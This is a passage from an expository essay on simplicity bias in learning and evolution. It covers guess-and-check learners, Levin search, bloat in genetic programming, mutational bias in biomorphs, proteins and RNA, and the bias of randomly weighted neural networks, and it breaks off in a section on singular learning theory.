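| 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ | about 10³⁰¹ | 7,043 |

The less probable target needs only 28 times as many examples, but no computer could ever make 10³⁰¹ guesses. For such targets, the result describes a typical hypothesis that fits the examples but gives no practical way to find one.

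It also implies that bad hypotheses soon become a tiny share of those that fit the data. With *p* = 2⁻²⁰ and 1,000 examples, hypotheses that are wrong in at least a tenth of cases have a combined posterior probability below about 1 in 860,000, except for training sets that are about that rare. Another search procedure would generalise badly here only if it landed on these hypotheses far more often than random guessing does.

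Berchenko (2024), in *Simplicity Bias in Overparameterized Machine Learning*, proves a similar result for functions built from random parts. In his main example, the learner builds large random trees of AND and OR operations on *n* yes-or-no inputs and their negations, and stops at the first tree that fits the examples. If the smallest tree for the target has *L* operations, a random tree computes the target with probability at least ¼ × (1/8*n*)^*L*. Berchenko shows that the learner then does better than chance on new cases once the number of examples is large enough compared with *L* times the logarithm of *n*.

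He applies this to black-and-white images of 784 pixels. With a million examples, he calculates that the learner avoids overfitting if some circuit of about 350,000 operations can classify the images. This figure seems too high, because he uses base-ten logarithms and leaves out the constants, while the proof uses natural logarithms. The bound in the proof gives about 12,000 operations if the learner is to classify 90 per cent of new images correctly. That is still a sizeable circuit, but the theorem also assumes that the images are drawn uniformly from all possible pixel patterns, nearly all of which look like static.

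Both guarantees assume that the encoding can produce the target exactly, that the training answers contain no errors, and that later cases come from the same source as the examples. Buzaglo and colleagues extend their guarantee to targets that fit the training data imperfectly, but the number of examples needed then grows with 1/ε² instead of 1/ε.

The size of *p* matters more than any of these conditions. A yes-or-no function of ten yes-or-no inputs is a list of 1,024 answers. If all 2¹⁰²⁴ such functions are equally likely, then *p* is 2⁻¹⁰²⁴ for every target, and the formula requires 7,209 examples. A learner that draws that many examples uniformly at random will on average have seen all but one of the 1,024 inputs, which leaves almost nothing to predict. The guarantee is therefore consistent with the no-free-lunch results. Guess-and-check learns quickly only when the encoding often produces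 the target, and no theorem about the learner can establish that this holds for real targets.

### Writing the preference down

Leonid Levin, who proved the coding theorem, also described a search in 1973 that favours short programs. Levin search runs all programs side by side and gives each program of *l* bits a share 2^(−*l*) of the computing time. If a program needs 1,000 steps, it finishes after the whole search has taken about a million steps if it is 10 bits long, and about a billion if it is 20 bits long. Each share equals the probability of typing that program by accident, but Levin chose the shares deliberately and the search involves no randomness. Levin search also favours fast programs, so a program ten bits longer than another finishes first if it runs more than 1,024 times as fast.

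Minimum description length is a rule that picks the hypothesis for which the length of its description plus the length of any corrections the data require is smallest. When the hypothesis must fit the data exactly, the rule picks the shortest one that does. After 010101, the nine-bit computer needs to read three bits to print 01010101 and nine to print any of the other three strings, so the rule always returns 01010101. Guess-and-check returns it 65 times in 68.

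Buzaglo and colleagues point out that a learner that chooses the most probable fitting hypothesis needs about as many examples as one that uses guess-and-check. But this rule fails if it compares codes instead of hypotheses, because each of the 68 fitting codes has a probability of 1/512 and none is the most probable. The rule works only if someone adds up the codes for each string or measures their lengths. Guess-and-check needs neither step, because a string with more codes turns up more often.

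This makes guess-and-check more sensitive to how the learner draws its codes. Suppose we remove the nine-bit computer's unread bits, leaving four complete codes of three bits and 256 of nine. The string 01010101 now has two codes and its three rivals have one each, so if the learner draws all 260 codes with equal probability, guess-and-check returns 01010101 only 40 per cent of the time. Minimum description length still returns it every time, because the code lengths have not changed. Buzaglo and colleagues make the same point that short descriptions ending in a marker lose their advantage if the learner discards the unread bits after the marker and draws uniformly from the complete descriptions.

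A preference written into a learner can also copy an unwritten bias in random generation. Dingle, Batlle and Owhadi (2022), in *Multiclass classification utilising an estimated algorithmic probability prior*, trained a learner to predict the general shape into which an RNA molecule folds. They estimated the complexity *K* of each shape and used 2^(−*K*) as the learner's starting guess at the shape's probability. For molecules of 100 letters, which had 17 shapes, these guesses correlated at 0.74 with how often random sequences fold into each shape. The written preference substantially improved accuracy with very few training examples but made no significant difference with many.

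### When each guess is a small change to the last

Guess-and-check starts over after every failure, which is why it needs so many guesses. A local search makes a small random change to its current candidate, then keeps or rejects it. This can be much faster, but the result may now depend on where the search began and how large its steps are.

On the nine-bit computer, suppose the learner has seen 010101 and starts with the code 101010110, which spells out 01010110. At each step it flips one of the nine bits at random, and undoes the flip if the new output no longer fits. Flipping the first bit gives 001010110, which prints 01 four times and also fits. Over a long enough search, the learner spends equal time at each of the 68 fitting codes, which gives the same proportions as guess-and-check. But after ten steps there is still a 31 per cent chance that it has never flipped the first bit, and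 so has only visited codes that spell a string out. If the learner stopped at the first code that fits, it would stay at 01010110. A learner that redraws all nine bits at each step is doing guess-and-check again, so its starting point doesn't matter.

A search that begins with a very short program tends to find simple hypotheses early, because a few small changes cannot make a short program complicated. This bias comes from the starting point and would disappear if the search began with a complicated program.

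Bramley, Zhao and colleagues (2023) argue in *Local Search and the Evolution of World Models* that people develop theories by local search, making small random changes to the theories they already hold. In one example, "magic eggs" change the length of any stick they touch. The new length is the old length times the number of stripes on the egg, minus the number of spots. A simple grammar that assembles rules from random parts produces this rule with a probability of only 1 in 31,104. Many participants suggested rules with "and", "or" or "if", and a grammar that could also express these would produce the right rule far less often. Bramley and colleagues conclude that people cannot be drawing whole theories independently.

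The evidence comes from earlier experiments. In one, people made a series of guesses about a logical rule, and each guess tended to resemble the one before. The experimenters compared two models of how people revise a rule. Tree regrowth deletes a random part of the rule, along with everything beneath it, and generates a replacement. Tree surgery changes only one element. People's guesses stayed closer to their earlier ones than tree regrowth predicted, and tree surgery matched them better. But the experimenters had designed tree surgery by hand to allow the kind of revision that tree regrowth could not make, so its better fit is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would have been.

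An experiment with the magic eggs gives stronger evidence that earlier guesses matter. Everyone saw the same six examples, three of which involved eggs without spots. One group saw the spotted eggs, made a guess, and then saw the rest. None of them found the exact rule, and their accuracy on new cases was 22 per cent. When the eggs without spots came first, almost half found the rule, and accuracy was 45 per cent. A learner that drew from the posterior would do equally well either way, because the same hypotheses fit all six examples regardless of their order.

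Bramley and colleagues explain the difference by supposing that people store a useful fragment, here "multiply the length by the stripes", and reuse it as a single part, so the rule takes fewer random steps to build. A misleading early fragment makes the right rule harder to reach. But the order effect does not show that the changes are random, because someone who reasoned deliberately would also benefit from seeing the easier examples first.

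### Why evolved programs grow

Genetic programming is a local search that works on a population of programs. It makes new programs by mutation or by crossover, which swaps parts between two parents, and it gives the fitter programs more offspring. The evolved programs usually grow, and they often keep growing long after they have stopped improving, although we might expect them to be short if random codes tend to produce simple outputs. Researchers call this growth bloat. *Computational Complexity Analysis of Genetic Programming* (2018) quotes a common definition, "program growth without (significant) return in terms of fitness".

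*Long-Term Evolution of Genetic Programming Populations* (2017) shows how closely this growth depends on selection. In its runs, programs grew explosively and kept growing after one of them had reached the highest possible fitness, and even after the whole population had first reached the same fitness. When the experimenters switched selection off for many generations, average program size rose and fell apparently at random.

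*On the Nature of the Phenotype in Tree Genetic Programming* (Banzhaf and Bakurov, 2024) recounts one explanation, from Langdon and Poli, of why programs tend to get longer. They argued that once improvements become rare, selection mainly preserves programs that behave like the current best one, so the search wanders among different codes for the same behaviour. By the same kind of counting as in the previous section, this tends to lead to longer programs, because any given behaviour has many more long codes than short ones.

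Another explanation is that useless code protects useful code. Most random changes to working instructions do harm, but changes to useless instructions are harmless. Suppose a program has two working instructions and each copy receives one mutation at a random position. If the program has no other instructions, the mutation always hits a working one. With 18 useless instructions added, it hits a working one only 10 per cent of the time.

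*The Struggle for Existence* (2023) describes a direct test of this idea. A small program dominated the population at first, but after 20,000 generations longer and longer mutants displaced it. The experimenters then gave every instruction its own chance of mutating, so that extra instructions no longer protected the working ones, and the longer programs lost their advantage. Programs in this system compete for limited computing time, so selection removes useless instructions that use up that time, and the instructions that accumulated were ones that never ran. The test is good evidence that protection can cause programs to grow, but it does not show that protection is the main cause of growth in systems that rely on crossover.

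Some explanations of growth under crossover don't depend on useless code. Crossover by itself leaves the average program size unchanged, but it produces many very small programs. If these are too small to do the task, selection discards them and the average rises. For example, programs of sizes 1, 1, 2, 4 and 12 have an average size of 4, and discarding the two smallest raises it to 6. Crossover then spreads the sizes out again, and the process repeats. The removal bias theory, which *A Survey on Techniques of Improving Generalization Ability of Genetic Programming Solutions* (2012) summarises, depends on useless code. Such code tends to sit in small branches near the bottom of the program tree, so a harmless deletion is usually small, while the branch that replaces it can be any size.

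In *Bridging Fitness With Search Spaces By Fitness Supremums*, Huang, Mei and colleagues (2025) propose another cause of growth in programs written as lists of instructions. They argue that, at a given distance from the best program, adding instructions is more likely to improve the offspring than removing them. These explanations are compatible, and different ones may dominate in different systems. For instance, the crossover explanation cannot account for program growth in a population that changes only by mutation.

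Bloat shows that random variation and selection don't always lead to short code. It is much weaker evidence against a bias towards simple behaviour, because code can grow without changing what it does. The expression *x* + (*y* − *y*) × *z* is longer than *x* but gives the same answer for all numbers. Banzhaf and Bakurov distinguish the code that mutation and crossover act on from the part of it that determines behaviour. They extracted that part from trees evolved on five benchmark datasets and found that it was much smaller than the full trees, which often grew unchecked. They conclude that in bloat the code grows but contains a much smaller working program.

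Their method replaces a branch of the tree with a smaller one that gives the same outputs on the training data. Two branches that agree on every training case may still differ on new ones, so a branch that looks useless by this test could affect how the program generalises.

It is also unclear whether bloat makes evolved programs generalise worse. *On the Generalization Bounds of Symbolic Regression with Genetic Programming* (2026) derives an upper limit on the error of evolved formulas. The limit rises with the number of possible tree structures, and the paper suggests that bloat may increase overfitting because there are more possible structures for longer trees. But this limit counts every structure equally, whereas in the guarantee for guess-and-check, the number of possible codes does not matter if the target remains probable. That guarantee does not apply directly to genetic programming,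 which does not draw its programs independently, but it does show that having many possible programs need not lead to overfitting.

Many practitioners control bloat with an explicit preference for small programs, called parsimony pressure. They may subtract a penalty for size from a program's fitness, or choose the smaller of two equally fit programs. *Destructiveness of Lexicographic Parsimony Pressure and Alleviation by a Concatenation Crossover* (2018) uses an artificial problem to show that even the tie-break can do harm. In this problem, a program has to gain several symbols before its fitness improves. Without the tie-break, it can gain them one at a time by chance, since each addition leaves its fitness unchanged. The tie-break selects the shorter program after each addition, so the search makes no progress.

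## Whether mutation favours simple forms in biological evolution

An organism's genome is a code, and development is the encoding that turns it into a body. Biologists call this encoding the genotype–phenotype map. The genotype is the genetic sequence, and the phenotype is the form it produces, such as the fold of a molecule or the shape of a leaf. Mutations arise regardless of their effect on the phenotype. Selection acts on the phenotype, so it cannot favour one genotype over another if both produce exactly the same form.

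Many genomes usually produce the same form, so many mutations are neutral, meaning they leave the form unchanged. If more genomes produce a simple form than a complex one, random mutation will produce the simple form more often, before selection acts.

### Simple forms leave more genes free

The counting is easy for Richard Dawkins's biomorphs, branching stick figures that he drew by computer for his book *The Blind Watchmaker* to show how much selection can achieve. Each has nine genes, all whole numbers. The first eight set the directions and lengths of the lines, and the ninth sets the number of growth stages. If the ninth gene is 1, the figure is a single vertical line, and only one of the other eight genes affects it. If the ninth gene is 2, the line splits into two mirror-image branches, and two more genes affect the figure.

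Martin, Camargo and Louis (2024), in *Bias in the arrival of variation can dominate over natural selection*, allowed seven values for each of the first eight genes and eight values for the ninth, which makes 46,118,408 genomes. A gene that does not affect the figure can take any of its seven values, so each unused gene multiplies the number of genomes for that figure by seven. Their formula gives these approximate counts:

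| Ninth gene | Unused genes | Genomes for each figure | Number of figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 1,647,086 | 4 |
| 2 | 5 | 33,614 | 170 |
| 3 | 3 | 686 | 8,400 |
| 4 | 1 | 14 | 410,000 |
| 5 to 8 | 0 | 2 | 11.5 million |

The unused genes have the same effect as the unread bits of a random program. Complex outputs are still common as a group, as they are on the nine-bit computer, because half of all genomes have a ninth gene of 5 or more and produce a figure from the bottom row.

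This formula counts any change in any line as a new form. To compare the figures by appearance, Martin and colleagues also drew every biomorph on a grid of 30 by 30 squares and counted two as the same if they filled the same squares. That left about 9.8 million forms. About nine million of these had only two genomes each, while the most common form had over a million times more genomes than the rarest. Under both measures of complexity they used, no complex figure was common, though some simple ones were rare.

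The result would be rather trivial if it depended entirely on one gene that switches others off. Martin and colleagues therefore held the ninth gene at 8, where the formula predicts no bias. A bias towards simple figures remained, though on a smaller scale. A vertical line, for example, can come from many overlapping lines of different lengths, as long as none of them leans to the side.

Most of the biomorphs Dawkins printed in his book are complex, and Martin and colleagues estimate that about two genomes produce each one. The bias therefore cannot explain why one of these complex biomorphs appears instead of another.

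### Proteins, RNA and a model of the yeast cell

In *Symmetry and simplicity spontaneously emerge from the algorithmic nature of evolution* (2022), Johnston, Dingle and colleagues looked for the same pattern in molecules. Many proteins work only after several of them have bound together into a complex. The researchers took about 34,000 complexes from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of protein structures, and measured the complexity of each by the number of different binding surfaces it needs. A ring of six identical proteins needs only two, because the front of each protein binds to the back of the next. A complex of six different proteins can need many more.

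The most frequent six-protein complexes all needed few binding surfaces and were highly symmetric. As a group, the complexes in the archive were much more symmetric than the full list of possible six-protein complexes.

To test whether this could happen without selection for symmetry, Johnston and colleagues used a model in which square tiles stand for proteins. The genome is a string of 384 bits that gives a number to each side of 16 kinds of tile. Sides numbered 1 stick to sides numbered 2, 3s to 4s, and so on. The computer puts down one tile and adds others at random wherever they stick, until no more fit. In the main simulations, fitness depended only on the size of the finished shape and was highest at 16 tiles.

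Johnston and colleagues simulated evolving populations in which all 13,079,255 possible shapes of 16 tiles were equally fit. Only 17 of these shapes look the same after a quarter turn, yet they made up about 30 per cent of the shapes that took over the populations. The researchers also drew 100 million genomes at random, without simulating evolution. The frequency of a 16-tile shape in this sample predicted how often it took over in the simulations.

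Johnston and colleagues plotted the general upper bound on output probability over these results, with the constant *a* set to 0.75, to illustrate how steeply frequency falls. Under this bound, ten more binding surfaces lower the highest possible probability by a factor of about 180. The frequencies of real protein complexes fell with complexity much as those of the tile shapes did. Johnston and colleagues acknowledge that the close match is probably due in part to chance, because the tile model is so simple.

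The evidence from RNA is more detailed. An RNA molecule is a chain of four kinds of unit that folds back and bonds with itself. Johnston and colleagues wrote each fold as a string, with brackets for bonded units and dots for unbonded ones, and estimated its complexity by compressing the string. For chains of 30 units, a database of natural RNA contained 17,603 different folds out of about three million possible ones, and most of the folds in the database were compressible. How often a fold appeared in the database correlated at 0.71 with how often random sequences produced it. Natural chains of 100 units hardly ever share an exact fold, so the researchers grouped those folds by general shape. The correlation was then 0.92, although it was based on fewer than twenty shapes.

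Martin and colleagues cite a finding that natural RNA chains of 126 units have 68 known general shapes, out of about a trillion possible ones. All 68 are among the 96 shapes that random sequences produce most often.

The last system was a 60-equation, 156-parameter model of how budding yeast controls its cell division. Johnston and colleagues multiplied the natural value of each parameter by a random factor between 0.25 and 2. They did this five million times, each time turning the concentration curve of one key molecular complex into a 50-bit string, as they did for the biological clock model. Complex curves were exponentially rarer than simple ones, and the curve of real yeast was both the simplest and the most probable. That last finding is less impressive than it sounds, because every sample varied the parameters of real yeast.

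### The arrival of the frequent

Selection does not always correct a bias in mutation. Suppose two new forms would both be improvements, but mutation produces the better one less often. Selection favours the better form if both are present, but the more common form may take over the whole population before the better one appears. Schaper and Louis (2014) named this effect in *The arrival of the frequent* and worked out how long each form takes to appear.

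In their model, a population has *N* individuals, each with a genome of *L* sites, and each site mutates with probability *μ* per generation. Let *φ* be the probability that a mutation turns the current form into some new form. The population then produces about *NLμφ* individuals with the new form in each generation. If the population contains many different genomes, the median wait for the first of them is

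*T* = ln 2 / (*NLμφ*)

The wait for a form to appear is inversely proportional to *φ*, so a form that is a thousand times less likely takes a thousand times longer. This holds even when nearly all members of a population have the same genome. In that case, a large population produces new forms no faster than a moderate one, because its members' mutations all lead to the same few neighbouring genomes.

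The wait for a new form to appear can vary enormously. Schaper and Louis simulated 100 RNA chains, each 20 units long, that all began with the same fold. The most common alternative folds appeared within about a thousand generations, but 42 per cent of the folds a single mutation away had still not appeared after two billion generations.

Martin and colleagues used biomorphs to test how two forms compete. They started each population of 500 with one figure, made two other figures fitter than it, and made all the rest lethal. With one mutation per 10,000 genes copied, the population had 0.45 mutations per generation. About 0.97 per cent of these produced the more common of the two fitter figures, and 0.019 per cent produced the rarer one, which was the fitter of the two. On average, the more common figure arose once in 230 generations and the rarer one once in 11,700. The rarer figure seldom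 took over first, whatever fitness values they gave the two.

A rough calculation shows why extra fitness helps so little. A new mutant can die out by chance even if it is fitter than the rest. In the standard approximation, a mutant with a small advantage *s* takes over with probability 2*s*, so one with an advantage of 2 per cent takes over about once in every 25 times it arises. The rarer figure can at most take over every time it arises, however fit it is. The more common figure arises 51 times as often, so with an advantage of only 2 per cent it would still take over first about two-thirds of the time. This assumes that both figures arise at constant rates, which Martin and colleagues warn is only an approximation.

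Selection can override the bias if the fitter form arrives early enough. A larger population or a higher mutation rate makes this more likely, at least when the population contains many different genomes. Once *NLμφ* is above 1, the form is likely to be present already when the environment begins to favour it. For the rarer biomorph, at the same mutation rate, this would require a population of about 5.8 million. The fitness difference matters most when the more common form has only a slight advantage, because that form then spreads more slowly, giving the fitter form more time to appear.

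However, raising the mutation rate doesn't always help the fitter form. Rare forms tend to have fewer neutral mutations, so at high rates more of their offspring lose the form. Schaper and Louis saw this in simulations of two competing RNA folds, where it was harder for the rarer fold to take over at high mutation rates unless its fitness advantage was large.

The fitter form may also take over later. In both sets of simulations, no single mutation led from the more common form to the fitter one, and Martin and colleagues counted only the first takeover. If such a mutation exists and the environment stays the same for long enough, the more common form can take over first and the fitter one can replace it later. The arrival of the frequent is therefore a better guide to which form takes over first than to which one eventually prevails.

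The bias is also weaker for some kinds of trait and from some starting points. Johnston and colleagues expect it to be weak where many genes each contribute to a trait and the population already contains plenty of variation. A mutation also starts from an existing genome, so it tends to produce a form similar to the old one. *Bounding phenotype transition probabilities via conditional complexity* therefore measures the complexity of a new form by how much extra information is needed to describe it when the old form is already known. By this measure, a complex tooth can easily mutate into a slightly different complex tooth. The measure gave useful estimates for several models, including those of seal teeth and the daily biological clock, but it is doubtful whether it works for a simple model of protein folding.

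### Whether symmetry is common because it works

Biologists had explanations for symmetry long before anyone applied Kolmogorov complexity to it. *Automated evaluation of quaternary structures from protein crystals* recounts an argument by Jacques Monod, Jeffries Wyman and Jean-Pierre Changeux. If identical proteins bind front to back, each added protein exposes a new free surface, so the chain keeps growing unless it closes into a ring. If two proteins bind face to face through the same surface, they leave no room there for a third. A stable complex of identical proteins therefore has to be symmetric. *Modeling and Structure Determination of Homo-Oligomeric Proteins* reports that under 5 per cent of such complexes lack symmetry.

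Closed complexes are also safer than endless chains of protein, which *Extent of Structural Asymmetry in Homodimeric Proteins* links to prion diseases and Alzheimer's. *The near-symmetry of protein oligomers* lists further advantages, including greater stability and fewer errors when the cell makes the parts. These are all reasons for selection to favour symmetric complexes once they exist.

Some chemical explanations for symmetry don't involve selection. *Extent of Structural Asymmetry in Homodimeric Proteins* mentions work by Shakhnovich and coworkers finding that random surfaces attract copies of themselves unusually strongly. This would make symmetric complexes arise often before selection acts, but for a reason unrelated to how short their descriptions are.

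The case that symmetry evolved because it is useful is stronger for whole bodies. According to *Lessons from nature*, matching left and right sides help an animal to move in a chosen direction, while radial symmetry suits one that floats with the current. Whalen, Chang and colleagues (2022) note in *Fluctuating Asymmetry in the Polymorphic Sand Cricket (Gryllus firmus)* that the left and right versions of structures used for locomotion often match more closely than those of other paired structures. Selection would predict this difference, but a general bias towards simple forms would not.

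Researchers disagree in a similar way about modularity, the building of organisms from parts that can change independently. *Emergence* (2025) recounts the economist Herbert Simon's point that modular systems can evolve much faster. Johnston and colleagues suggest that modularity may instead follow from simplicity, because simple parts have more neutral mutations and can more easily gain a new function without losing the old one. In *Algorithmically probable mutations reproduce aspects of evolution*, Hernández-Orozco, Kiani and Zenil (2018) found that modules evolved in simulations with a simplicity bias. But they deliberately gave the mutations that bias, so we cannot infer from their results whether real mutations have it.

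The tile simulations are the clearest evidence that symmetry can become common without being an advantage, since all shapes of 16 tiles were equally fit. But Johnston and colleagues did apply some selection. They gave zero fitness to any genome whose tiles grew without limit or formed different shapes on different runs, because proteins that do either are usually harmful. A genome that uses only one kind of tile can pass this test only if its tiles close up symmetrically, as Monod and his coauthors argued for proteins. The counting argument explains why genomes that need few binding surfaces are so common, but the symmetry of their shapes seems to result partly from this test.

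For real proteins, Johnston and colleagues conclude that their evidence strongly favours a bias in which forms arise over "some as yet undiscovered adaptive process". This seems too strong. Stability and closure are already known adaptive explanations, and they also predict that most complexes will be symmetric, so the frequencies in the archive do not distinguish well between the two explanations.

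RNA makes it easier to separate the effects of mutation and selection, because the mutational bias predicts how frequent particular folds will be and the usual advantages of symmetry do not apply. The folds that random sequences produce most often are also common in nature, even though random sequences have never been under selection. An explanation based on function alone would have to account for why useful folds are so often the ones that random sequences produce. Selection is still needed to explain which sequences organisms keep, since a random sequence is unlikely to do any particular job.

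Sebastian Ocklenburg and Annakatrin Mundorf raised the case of brains, where asymmetry may be useful. Johnston and colleagues agreed in *Reply to Ocklenburg and Mundorf* (2022) and predicted that earlier forms should be simpler than later ones and that random mutations should tend to make forms simpler. The first prediction is a weak test, because a lineage that starts simple has little room to become simpler, whatever drives its evolution. The second is a better test if experimenters examine the mutants before selection removes any.

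Martin and colleagues cite experiments of this kind on mouse teeth. Mutations seemed to simplify teeth more often than they made them more complex, because added complexity requires coordinated changes in several developmental pathways. They also cite family trees of flowering plants, in which leaves evolved simpler shapes more often than more complex ones. This evidence is weaker because all of those leaves had survived selection. *Evolution as fitness landscape navigation* (2026) describes a model of leaf development in which the bias could produce this trend without selection, but selection may still be the cause in real plants.

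All of this evidence is about forms. If we think of evolution as a search, forms are the hypotheses and survival is the test of fit, so a bias towards simple forms is an inductive bias of the search. That does not make it a bias in how any organism learns. Mutation may well produce simple learning mechanisms more often than complex ones, but a simple mechanism need not prefer simple hypotheses. The learner that treats all 256 eight-bit strings as equally likely, for example, is about as simple as a learner can be.

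## What functions a neural network computes when its weights are random

A neural network's architecture, an arrangement of neurons in successive layers, determines which function a given set of weights computes. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results and an adjustable offset, and applies a fixed formula, the activation function, to the total. To find out which functions an architecture favours, a researcher can set all the weights and offsets at random, record the network's output for every possible input, and repeat this many times. Because the network isn't trained, any preference must come from the architecture and from how the researcher draws the weights.

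A single neuron is small enough to check by hand. Suppose it has two inputs, *x*₁ and *x*₂, each 0 or 1, and outputs 1 if *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + *b* is above zero and 0 otherwise. If the two weights and the offset *b* can each be −1, 0 or 1, there are 27 possible settings. There are 16 possible functions of two such inputs, because a function assigns 0 or 1 to each of the four input pairs.

| Function | Number of functions | Codes for each |
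|---|---|---|
| Always 0 | 1 | 12 |
| Always 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Others that some code produces | 11 | 1 |
| Those that no code produces | 3 | 0 |

With an offset of −1, the total is above zero only if both weights and both inputs are 1. Eight of the nine weight settings therefore give "always 0", and the weights matter as little as the unread bits of a program. The function "both inputs are 1" needs one exact setting of all three numbers. "Not both" is about as simple to describe, but no allowed setting produces it because it would need an offset above 1.

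### The first experiment on larger networks

In *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018), Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis did the same for a network with seven yes-or-no inputs, two layers of 40 neurons and one yes-or-no output. Its neurons used the ReLU function, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. The seven inputs have 128 possible combinations, so each function can be written as a string of 128 bits, and there are 2¹²⁸ possible functions, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸.

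Some of these functions came up many times in the ten billion draws. If all were equally likely, almost certainly none would have come up twice. The *r*th most common function had a probability of about 1/(89*r*), or 1.1 per cent for the most common one. Valle Pérez and colleagues extended this formula to all 2¹²⁸ functions and estimated that their probabilities span 39 orders of magnitude. Most of that range is extrapolation, because a sample of ten billion cannot measure probabilities much below one in ten billion.

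The frequent functions all had low Lempel–Ziv complexity, as the general upper bound on output probability predicts. They also tended to have short logical expressions. Drawing the weights from a uniform distribution instead of a bell curve made little difference. As *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) notes, the idea that random networks define a prior over functions predates this experiment, but the claim that this prior favours simple functions is more recent.

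Simple functions are common among random networks, and trained networks generalise well, but the experiment did not show that the first fact explains the second. Some other property of the networks might be responsible. Testing this meant changing the simplicity bias to see whether generalisation changed with it, which was difficult in ReLU networks because their bias hardly responds to the choice of weights. *A Fine-Grained Spectral Perspective on Neural Networks* (2019) pointed to a way of changing the bias by showing that, with an S-shaped activation function in place of ReLU, it disappeared as the weights became more spread out.

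### Weakening the bias

Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, used this effect to vary the bias. They kept the seven inputs but used ten layers of 40 neurons with the tanh activation function, which maps every number to between −1 and 1. They drew the weights from a bell curve centred on zero and varied its standard deviation from 1 to 8.

The spread of the weights determines whether the network is in an ordered or a chaotic regime. Similar inputs lead to similar outputs in the ordered regime, while in the chaotic regime the layers magnify small differences, so changing one input can alter the output unpredictably. A standard deviation of 1 is near the border between the regimes, and 8 is far into the chaotic one. ReLU networks don't switch regimes in this way because ReLU doesn't compress large numbers. If a ReLU network has no offsets,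 doubling all the weights in a layer doubles the network's output, so a yes-or-no answer based on the output's sign stays the same.

The chaotic network still has a strong simplicity bias by one measure. Mingard and colleagues estimate that its simplest functions are about 10²⁵ times as probable as the average function. But the average probability is 3 × 10⁻³⁹, so each of these simple functions turns up only about once in 30 trillion draws.

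Such a large bias is still too weak because there are so many complex functions. The number of functions with complexity *K* grows roughly as 2^*K*, while the probability of each one in the network with a standard deviation of 1 falls roughly as 2^(−*K*). The two effects cancel, so random weights are about equally likely to give a function at any level of complexity. The nine-bit computer has a similar balance between its four repetitive strings and all the rest.

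A slightly weaker bias would upset this balance. If the probability of each function fell as 2^(−0.9*K*), the combined probability of all functions of a given complexity would double with every ten extra bits. Functions with a complexity of 120 would together be about a thousand times as likely as those with a complexity of 20, although each individual function would be far less likely.

Mingard and colleagues then trained both networks on 64 of the 128 inputs until they made no errors, and tested them on the other 64. About 1.8 × 10¹⁹ functions fit any such training set, and one picked uniformly at random does no better than chance on the test inputs. When the target function was simple, the network with the stronger bias made far fewer errors than the chaotic one. It usually learned a function simpler than the target, while the chaotic network learned a more complex one. The gap in errors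 narrowed for more complex targets, and both networks did badly on very complex ones.

They also tried discarding every solution above a chosen level of complexity. Once the limit was high enough to admit the target, raising it further made the chaotic network perform worse but hardly affected the strongly biased one. With 100 training inputs, the two networks' solutions did not overlap in complexity. In 10,000 samples, the strongly biased network's solutions all stayed below about 70 on the Lempel–Ziv measure, while the chaotic network's were all above it. As with guess-and-check, a network that can express many complex functions need not overfit if random weights rarely produce them.

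### Predicting the result of training

If the bias of random networks explains how trained networks generalise, that bias and the data should be enough to predict the result of training. Mingard and colleagues made this prediction using Bayes' rule. As in the guarantee for guess-and-check, a function that is wrong on a fraction *ε* of all inputs fits *m* random examples with probability (1 − *ε*)^*m*. For example, a function that is wrong on one of 128 inputs has a 61 per cent chance of fitting 64 random examples.

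They could not list all 2¹²⁸ functions, so they grouped them by complexity. For each level *K*, they took the five functions they could find with the fewest errors and averaged their chances of fitting the data. They multiplied this average by *P*(*K*), the probability that random weights give a function of complexity *K*:

*P*(*K* given the data) ∝ *P*(*K*) × average of (1 − *ε*)^*m*

The first factor depends only on the network, and the second only on the target. When the target is simple, most functions with few errors are also simple. Larger training sets concentrate the second factor more sharply around the target's complexity.

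The product matched the main features of the complexities that the trained networks reached, for both networks and for several targets and training set sizes. The results were similar whether the calculation used the best function at each level or the best 50. This is good evidence that the prior matters, because the calculation leaves out the steps of training.

The formula still explains past results more than it forecasts new ones. It requires knowing the target to count a function's errors, and it predicts only how complex the learned function will be. It also treats the training examples as independent draws, which is inaccurate when they make up half of all inputs. In that case, a function with one wrong answer has a 50 per cent chance of fitting the training set, but the formula gives 61 per cent.

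Spreading out the weights also changes where training starts, so the chaotic network may generalise badly because training goes wrong from there, whatever its prior. Mingard and colleagues partly answer this objection by calculating the posterior exactly for infinitely wide networks, without any training. The results were close to those of the trained networks, though how closely random sampling and gradient descent agree in general is a separate dispute.

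The pattern also appeared on two standard image datasets, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs). Larger weights and more layers both made tanh networks generalise worse. Scrambling a quarter or half of the digit labels, which makes the target more complex, shrank the advantage of the more strongly biased network. These systems were too large to compute the full prediction. Mingard and colleagues also could not make the bias much stronger than usual, so their experiments mostly show what happens when it is too weak.

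### Why some functions take up more room

The single neuron had 27 codes. Real weights vary continuously, so instead of counting codes, we measure the volume of the weight settings that produce a given function or a close approximation of it.

Two small models show how different these volumes can be. Each has two weights between −1 and 1, and the correct output is always 0. In the first, each weight has its own input, so the output is *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂. In the second, a single input is multiplied by one weight and then the other, so the output is *w*₁*w*₂*x*. If every input is −1 or 1 at random, the average squared error is *w*₁² + *w*₂² for the first model and *w*₁²*w*₂² for the second.

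Suppose we accept any error below 0.0001. In the first model, the weights must lie within a circle of radius 0.01, which has an area of about 0.0003. In the second, the product of the weights must be between −0.01 and 0.01. These weights form a cross-shaped region along the two axes with an area of 4 × 0.01 × (1 + ln 100), or about 0.22. The square has an area of 4, so random weights succeed about once in 12,700 draws in the first model and once in 18 in the second.

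The second model succeeds more often because of redundancy. If one of its weights is 0, the output is 0 whatever the other weight is, so the other weight can take any value, like an unread bit. Solutions with this freedom are called degenerate. The advantage grows as we demand more accuracy. If we lower the acceptable error to 0.000001, the first area shrinks by a factor of 100 and the second by only about 7.

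Singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed, describes how such volumes shrink. For a small acceptable error *ε*, measured above the lowest possible error, the volume *V*(*ε*) is approximately proportional to

*ε*^*λ* × (−log *ε*)^(*m*−1)

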